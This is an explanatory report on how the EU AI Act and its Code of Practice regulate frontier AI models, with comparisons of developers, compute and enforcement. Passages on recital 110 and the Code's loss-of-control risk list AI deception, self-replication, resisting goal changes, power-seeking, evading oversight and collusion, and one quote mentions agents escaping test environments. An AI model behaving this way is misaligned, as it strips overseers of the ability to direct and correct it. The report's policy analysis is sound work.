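# The European Union and Frontier AI: Its Rules and Its Role Beside the United States and China

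## Who builds frontier AI and who regulates it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, which can write software, work through research problems and carry out long office tasks. In December 2026, American companies build nearly all of them, and Chinese companies are some months behind. The European Union has no company at the frontier, but it has the most detailed binding law on such models, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. Its rules therefore apply mostly to firms whose engineers, chips and owners are elsewhere, while its own citizens and businesses depend on what those firms sell. What such a law can achieve depends partly on how far the EU is behind in building frontier AI, and partly on what one expects AI to become.

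### The developers

The leading American developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta competes with them. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Europe has one main developer, Mistral, in Paris.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, rates models on an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations in coding, science, knowledge work and general knowledge. The scores below come from the version it launched on 27 October 2026. Mistral's score comes from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a machine-written summary that no human checked before publication, so the score deserves slightly less trust than the others.

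| Developer | Country | Best model on the index | Score | Weights public in late October? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | No |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | No |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | No |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Not yet |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | 25 | Not yet |

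An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. Chinese firms publish their weights more readily than the leading American firms do, so their models are an option for European businesses that want to run a model on their own servers. But the best model that anyone could download in late October was 26 points behind the leader, and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36.

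Mistral Large 4 had done better a few weeks earlier, scoring 38 on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, according to Downing (2026) in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. That put Mistral behind four Chinese developers but ahead of everyone else outside the US and China. Artificial Analysis then moved 60% of the index to private test sets or held-out answers. According to Le Fil IA, twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The weaker models may have learned the public test questions in training, but the new index also has harder tasks, which could produce the same pattern.

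*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by the nonprofits RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, puts the European lag at six to twelve months. The report examined Magistral Medium, Mistral's best model of 2025, which scored 75.3% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 85.1% for DeepSeek's V3.1 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That comparison is now more than a year old. The October index scores cannot be converted into months, but the best European score is less than half the best American one, which gives no reason to think that the lag has shrunk.

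Europe also produces fewer models than the United States or China. Negele and colleagues cite three notable European models in 2024, against 40 American and 15 Chinese, leaving out Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (The Straits Times, November 2026), Soumaya Keynes counted one European model among the top 64.

### Computing power and money

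Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), a model that takes more than 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to train. Several laws use training compute as a sign of capability because developers can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. It is only a rough sign, partly because algorithms improve. Negele and colleagues estimate that they become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a given capability would take a third as many operations next year and a ninth as many the year after, so increasingly capable models would fall below any fixed legal threshold. The number of parameters is also an unreliable sign of capability. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OLMo 3.1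 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to cleaner training data.

The other quantity is computing capacity, the stock of AI chips that a country or company can use, which analysts usually express as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Negele and colleagues gave Europe about 5% of the world total and the US roughly 75%. The American figure dates from spring 2025, when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that the US had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large GPU clusters and China had 15%. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) has the newest figures, which use data from November and give the US 72%, China 9.9% and the EU 5.1%. Per inhabitant, the US has 19 times as much capacity as the EU.

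These two sets of numbers were compiled differently, so the gap between them doesn't show that the American share is slipping. The older set covers large clusters. For the newer one, Epoch AI tracks chips through customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. By this method, the US acquired 72% of all the AI compute bought since 2022 (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*) and 78% of what was bought in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful.

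Europe's share is 5% in both sets of figures. If both are roughly right, European capacity has grown about as fast as the world's, which Stanford HAI estimates has increased by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Some of the chips in Europe very likely belong to American companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

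Negele and colleagues put the EU's share of world AI venture funding at 6%, but that figure comes from a 2024 publication and so predates most of the present boom. The EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute tracker has 2025 data on a different measure, private AI investment relative to the size of the economy, and puts the EU at about 5% of the American level. A broader OECD count of venture capital in all AI firms puts it at 12%. Public money does not close the gap. The EU is offering €10 billion towards seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, as AP (2026) reported in July, while Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. China is far behind in revenue too. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

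The EU does, however, use AI about as much as the United States. In the same tracker, generative AI use among individuals in the EU is 109% of the American level, business adoption is 101%, and the share of graduates in science and engineering is 113%. In 2025 Negele and colleagues still counted the spread of AI through the economy among Europe's weaknesses, so either adoption has caught up or the two sources measure it differently. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of experts, starts from the premise that Europe uses AI heavily but produces little of it. Its main aim is guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI, because a successful European project would cost so much.

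### The European bodies

Several EU institutions share responsibility for regulating AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, amend the proposals and must both agree before they become law. Neither supervises companies; the AI Office, part of the Commission, does this for general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers, and the Commission can fine them. National authorities police most other AI products. Member states also keep control of defence and national security, so the AI Office has no mandate there, unlike the British and American government institutes that test frontier models. Negele and colleagues call the office's legal powers over frontier companies unique in the world, but they say its resources and rules hold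 it back. Its starting budget was €46 million, less than half that of the UK's AI Security Institute, and its pay and hiring rules make it slow to recruit technical staff. The EU's practice of deciding by consensus slows the office further in a geopolitical crisis.

### Two views of what there is to regulate

Whether these bodies have the right law depends on a disagreement older than the AI Act. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave one side its name in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies that transformed society, such as electricity and the internet. They reject treating AI as a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

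They argue that a new AI capability takes time to have effects because somebody has to build a product around it, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators and professions have to adjust. Each step limits the pace, and a more capable model removes few of these limits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want policymakers to ask how to make testing faster, whereas others stop at pointing out the bottleneck. The November essay also concedes two points its critics might not expect, that AI may automate AI research and that capabilities will probably keep improving quickly.

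The speed-limit argument does not cover misuse, since an attacker need not wait for organisations to change. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, and in May 2026 they made a separate argument about misuse. They argue that governments could contain nuclear weapons, at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the techniques are widely known and rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. A rule that keeps dangerous models out of circulation would therefore steadily lose effect. They want regulators to build resilience instead, meaning defences spread across society, and they set a high bar for "extraordinary" measures. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on harms not yet shown, burdens companies for what third parties might do, or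 bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on that scale, and they consider it useful because it can give defenders time to prepare.

The October index gives some reason to doubt the "within months" premise. If the best downloadable model is 26 points behind the best closed one, a chokepoint at the frontier provides more time than the May essay assumes. It is hard to say how much more, and the United States would control the chokepoint in any case.

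The rival view has many versions, but Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks its core into a chain of claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress dramatically. The second is that this feedback loop will soon produce superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. EU law does not define "superintelligence". Many who hold this view also fear a loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

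The best argument that AI could outpace regulation is that AI companies can adopt it faster than other institutions. Hospitals and ministries adopt technology slowly, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model exists, with no clinical trial to run and no customer to persuade. If AI begins to automate its own development, it will do so first inside these companies. A system could then go from useful to uncontrollable within one firm before any outside institution had begun to adapt, and a law that waits for evidence of harm would come too late. Negele and colleagues add that once leading models automate AI development, a European lag of a few months is more likely to widen than to close. They think it plausible that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, will arrive between 2030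 and 2040 or even earlier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has suggested an earlier date. At a budget conference in 2025, she recalled that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

A regulator who accepted this view would want to examine what companies are building before release, including models they use only internally. It would also want limits based on what a model can do, regardless of how customers use it, and the power to halt training or deployment. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were responding in May, makes a similar demand with a simpler argument. He argues that AI's dangers can emerge without warning, even to its developers, and that this justifies barring companies from selling some products.

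Both camps care about evidence on whether AI can do open-ended research. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results a computer can check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. They plan to repeat the trials with newer models, which is necessary because such findings quickly go out of date.

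Some critics object to the terms in which frontier AI is discussed. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and the same month a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) treats both statements as metaphors that draw public concern and lawmaking away from what the systems actually do. This is a fair criticism of speeches, but it leaves open what legislators should do if the feedback loop turns out to be real.

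On the first view, the gains from AI come from using it, and Europe's position looks respectable because Europeans use AI about as much as Americans do. On the second view, Europe's position is alarming. The AI Act reflects both views. Most of it regulates products according to their use, while a smaller part places extra duties on general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", which it identifies first by the amount of compute used to train them.

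## How the EU AI Act treats the most capable models

The AI Act sets its rules for general-purpose models in Chapter V, which contains six of the Act's 113 articles. Most of the other articles are product-safety law, which the EU has long applied to toys, lifts and medical devices. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing for its members, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by what they can do. A model is the trained component, such as GPT-6 Astra, and a system is the product that a company builds around it, such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applications.

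### Rules for products

The Act's product-safety part sorts AI systems into four levels of risk according to their use. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass scraping of faces to build recognition databases. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as marking exams, deciding on loans, sorting CVs and assisting in robotic surgery. Companies that sell systems for these uses must manage the risks, check their training data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. The third level requires only disclosure; for example, a chatbot's provider must tell users that they are talking to a machine. The Act places no specific obligations on other systems. Smuha points out in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the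 Act covers uses of AI across all sectors.

This scheme depends on a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The definition works for a CV screener, whose maker knows what it is for, but works poorly for a model that can screen CVs, find software vulnerabilities and tutor children, and whose developer specifies no particular purpose. If a small software firm builds a recruitment product on a frontier model, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it had no part in training the model and usually cannot inspect its internal workings.

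### A chapter added after ChatGPT

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council's drafts already had some provisions on general-purpose AI, but the Parliament was still working on its position. The Parliament's June 2023 version went furthest, with specific duties for what it called "foundation models".

Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted regulating foundation models. In a joint paper of November 2023, they argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without any penalties. France and Germany hoped their young national developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would catch up with American companies.

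In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on a compromise under which all general-purpose models would carry light duties, mostly documentation, and the most capable would carry heavier ones. The three governments failed to prevent binding duties, but they got part of what they wanted, because the articles on the most capable models are short and general, and a voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail.

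### What counts as a general-purpose model

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This exception is important for models that are only ever used inside the company.

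The definition sets no compute threshold, so the Commission set one in guidelines it published in July 2025. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. This includes nearly every commercial language model but excludes most university projects. A smaller or more efficient variant also counts if the developer made it from a larger model that met the test, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Without that rule, a developer could avoid the obligations by training a large model and offering only a compressed version.

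These guidelines are not binding. The Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it also says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that disagrees with the 10²³ threshold can therefore ignore it and defend its own reading of the Act in court, though few will find this worthwhile because the duties at that level are so light.

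### Systemic risk

Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely "across the value chain", from the model to the products that depend on it.

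Under this definition, a model's status depends on its competitors. In its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission accepts that the list of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. A model could qualify in 2024 and be removed in 2027, though no less capable, because others had overtaken it. Removing it is reasonable if defenders have adapted, for instance by fixing the software flaws that a model of that strength can find. But if the model can help somebody make a pathogen, removal is less reasonable, because that capability stays dangerous however many better models exist.

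Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as established with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because companies and regulators could argue about benchmarks for years, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is a hundred times the one for a general-purpose model and implies a training cost of at least tens of millions of dollars. California later set its own threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

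Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons, drawing on the Act's recitals, notes that developers usually know early because they have to reserve computing capacity before training begins. The provider can argue in that notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The guidelines require this argument to rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

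A developer some way behind the frontier might benefit from this exception. Mistral Large 4, for instance, is far behind the leading American models, so if Mistral used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, the company could argue that the model clearly does not match the most advanced ones. The text supports this reading, but it also supports a narrower one. The Commission could answer that "exceptionally" refers to unusual cases, such as a very large model with a narrow range of skills, and that the word would lose its meaning if every model outside the leading group could rely on the exception.

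The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if the compute rule doesn't cover it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, the model's scalability and the tools it can use. Another criterion is impact on the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users there. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

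### The threshold at work

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token.

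Of two well-known models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Relative to 10²⁵ |
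|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | a third of the threshold |

Meta and DeepSeek used about the same amount of text, yet the estimates of training compute differ by a factor of more than eleven. The models differed far less in ability, and in DeepSeek's own tests V3 did better than Llama on most benchmarks. The presumption therefore applied to Llama but not to a model that was at least as capable. To reach the threshold with the same design, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it used.

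The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, since both are meant to improve the model before release. For V3, this additional work would have to use twice as much compute as the main run for the total to reach 10²⁵. The legal count excludes the compute a model uses after release to work through a problem step by step before answering, although companies now gain a good deal of capability this way.

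According to recital 111, a threshold should be a strong predictor of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Training compute was a fairly good predictor as long as developers built similar models in similar ways, but it becomes less reliable each time someone finds a method that needs less compute. If efficiency triples each year, as Negele and colleagues estimate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10²³ in late 2026, less than four times the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

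The leading companies have kept increasing their compute, so the threshold has also become too low to single out the frontier. At the end of 2024, the Commission wrote that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. A fixed threshold covers large models that are no longer near the frontier and misses efficient ones that can do what alarmed legislators in 2023. Raising it would exclude more of the large but unremarkable models, but it would also miss more of the efficient, capable ones.

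In principle, the Act also covers efficient models, because high-impact capabilities bring a model into the category whatever its compute. The developer of a sparse model that matches the best in the world must therefore notify the Commission even if training used well below 10²⁵ FLOP. But the Act does not specify which benchmarks show that a model has reached this level, and a company that would prefer not to know can easily find a test on which its model trails. Designation then depends on whether the AI Office notices and has the staff to build a case.

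I would still not conclude that the compute threshold was a mistake.

A developer can calculate the training compute figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it against the chips and the electricity bill, without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence. The figure gives the AI Office an easy way to identify which models to examine. It needs to be used alongside capability benchmarks, which Article 51 already allows for. Under that article, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which change technical details of a law without a new legislative procedure, to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when technical progress makes this necessary.

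The Commission has not used this power. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026 and remains in force in December. In February, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. If the Commission adopted a new figure this month, the Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, so the change would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

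### What providers have to do

Under Article 53, the provider of any general-purpose model has four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and to give it to the AI Office on request
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for authors who have reserved their rights
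- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office

The information that model providers give other companies links the two halves of the Act, because the small firm with the recruitment product needs it to meet its own high-risk duties. *General-purpose AI models*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

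Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption therefore spares small developers paperwork but not those at the frontier, which is sensible, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. Recital 114 calls for such evaluations in particular before the model first goes on the market. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without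 undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, since most of the other precautions would be pointless if the model's weights were stolen. According to recital 115, this protection may have to continue through the model's whole life.

Under these duties, the provider chooses and runs the tests, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and releases the model. It needs no licence, and Article 55 names no capability at which it must stop. A medicine's manufacturer, by contrast, has to persuade a regulator before the first sale. The Commission can intervene after release, and Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 it can impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. The Act also leaves open what counts as a good evaluation or an adequate mitigation. Harmonised European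 standards would normally settle this, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. It refers companies to the Code of Practice instead.

A company that modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B this is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The Commission wanted to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without heavy obligations. This threshold has the same weakness as the main one, because a small amount of training, far below a third of the original compute, can remove safeguards such as refusals from an open-weight model.

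### Control and self-replication

Recital 110 is the strongest evidence that the legislators had more in mind than faulty products. It begins with familiar harms, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and damage to democratic processes. It then lists risks that international discussions had identified by 2024, including lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"; and models copying themselves or training other models.

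Training other models is a small version of the feedback loop that some people expect to make AI superintelligent. The recital does not mention superintelligence or describe a system that permanently escapes human control. Still, a provider would struggle to defend leaving loss of control out of its risk assessment, because the legislators named that risk.

A recital explains the purpose of a law and helps courts to interpret it, but creates no duties of its own. The binding rule is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the definition of that term covers only actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. The two views of AI would part ways here. A company that regards AI as normal technology could argue that nobody can reasonably foresee a model evading its developers. The reply would be that recital 110 treats the risk as one to examine,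 and that the leading developers already test for it. On this reading, which seems to me the better one,

 providers have to look for signs of the problem even if they consider it unlikely. What they must do on finding them is much less clear. "Mitigate" could mean better monitoring, a delayed release or the end of a training run, and the Act does not choose between these.

The wording also shows how much the newer layer borrows from the older one. The definition describes even a threat to society as a whole as having a significant impact on "the Union market". The EU adopted the Act mainly under its power to harmonise the internal market, so this language is unsurprising, and a disaster on that scale would affect the market. But the wording ties the duties to models that companies offer in that market, while the risks in recital 110 could begin in a data centre on another continent.

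### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act in July 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules but did not change the main dates for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
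|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
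| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Omnibus also softened some duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must take measures to support that understanding. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate law on machines by August 2028.

The Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. Its changes for frontier companies concern supervision. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. There are exceptions, such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. If OpenAI builds a new product on its own GPT model, the AI Office oversees both unless an exception applies. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve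 a code of practice through an implementing act. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. A new clause entitles the AI Office to adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee funding.

Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, attacked the wider Digital Omnibus package as deregulation when the Commission proposed it in November 2025. They argued that "simplification" was a euphemism for giving in to industry, and that people rejected for a job or loan by an algorithm would wait longer for protection the EU had already promised.

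The Commission replied that the rules were not ready to apply. It said consultations during 2025 had revealed practical problems, and it wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The facts largely support this. The European standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. Companies would have had to prove compliance with requirements that nobody had yet translated into technical terms. The recitals add that the changes do not reduce the protection the Act seeks to achieve. The legislators also dropped the flexible start and wrote fixed dates into the law, which removed the risk that late standards would delay the rules indefinitely.

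The claim that protection is undiminished is harder to accept. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the Omnibus makes clear that selling one unit exempts all later units of the same type. Moving the date by sixteen months therefore delays protection and also lets companies bring more systems to market under the exemption, some of which could remain in use for years. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, and frequent software updates may bring many other systems under the rules sooner.

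The charge of deregulation mostly does not apply to frontier models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause. That reading is least accurate for the most capable models, because their providers received no extra time. By October, critics were focusing on the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents that escape their test environments and deceive people, and promised to keep enforcing it.

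## The Code of Practice for frontier companies

Article 55 sets duties for providers of models with systemic risk but gives little detail on how to meet them. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the lighter duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, is forty pages long and concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

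### Who wrote it and what signing does

The Commission left the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to outsiders. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission had appointed nine months earlier. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald chaired the safety chapter with Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly a thousand participants contributed to the Code as a whole. The third draft had sixteen commitments for the most capable models, and the final text has ten.

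Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies with the Act, but the AI Office can still find that it broke the law. According to the chapter itself, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Some supporters suggest that signing brings more protection. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that companies that follow the Code gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the law. Under the Act, only harmonised European standards have that effect, and none exists yet for general-purpose models.

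The benefits of signing the Code are mostly practical. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would provide. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, also list potentially fewer audits and easier information requests as benefits.

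Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties under Article 55 and must show in some other way that they meet them. In practice, the Code has become the standard for these companies too. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, interprets the August 2026 requests to mean that the office expects a company either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters by another route. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

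### The framework

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing policy on how it assesses and limits systemic risks. The Code requires the company to finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must set out when the company will run extra tests during development, which risks it will accept, what safeguards it will add as models become more dangerous, and who is responsible. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model.

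At least once a year after release, the company reviews whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. Each revision needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has written a sample framework for an imaginary developer. It drew mainly on the safety chapter but cautioned that the sample might not fully adhere to the Code.

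The Code also requires forecasts, which is unusual for product regulation. For each risk that a company divides into tiers, it must estimate when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. For loss of control, this means telling a European regulator roughly when it expects to build a model that is harder to control than any it has now.

### The four risks every signatory must assess

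The chapter names four risks that a signatory has to assess for every model it covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier, or increases the harm they could do.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
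- **Harmful manipulation:** the model strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also search more widely for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include discrimination, threats to economic security and the concentration of power.

Because loss of control is on the compulsory list, signatories must assess it even if they consider it too far-fetched to be foreseeable. They must write scenarios of how it could arise, and the chapter suggests possible sources: deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, power-seeking, and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. The last of these is the feedback loop that recital 110 mentioned only in passing.

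### What a developer has to test

For each risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

For loss of control, the chapter lists a model's abilities that could contribute to the risk, including long-range planning, recognising when it is being tested, evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. It separately lists tendencies, such as seeking power or colluding with other models. A model can be able to deceive its overseers without tending to do so, and a developer would want to know about both. The lists are there to guide the company's analysis, but the company chooses which tests to run.

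The rules on how to test are more demanding. Evaluators need relevant expertise, adequate computing power and enough time, which the chapter says is at least 20 business days in most cases. They should be able to use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and read its written reasoning where appropriate. They must also try hard to bring out what the model can do, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. Some testing must be open-ended so that evaluators can find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

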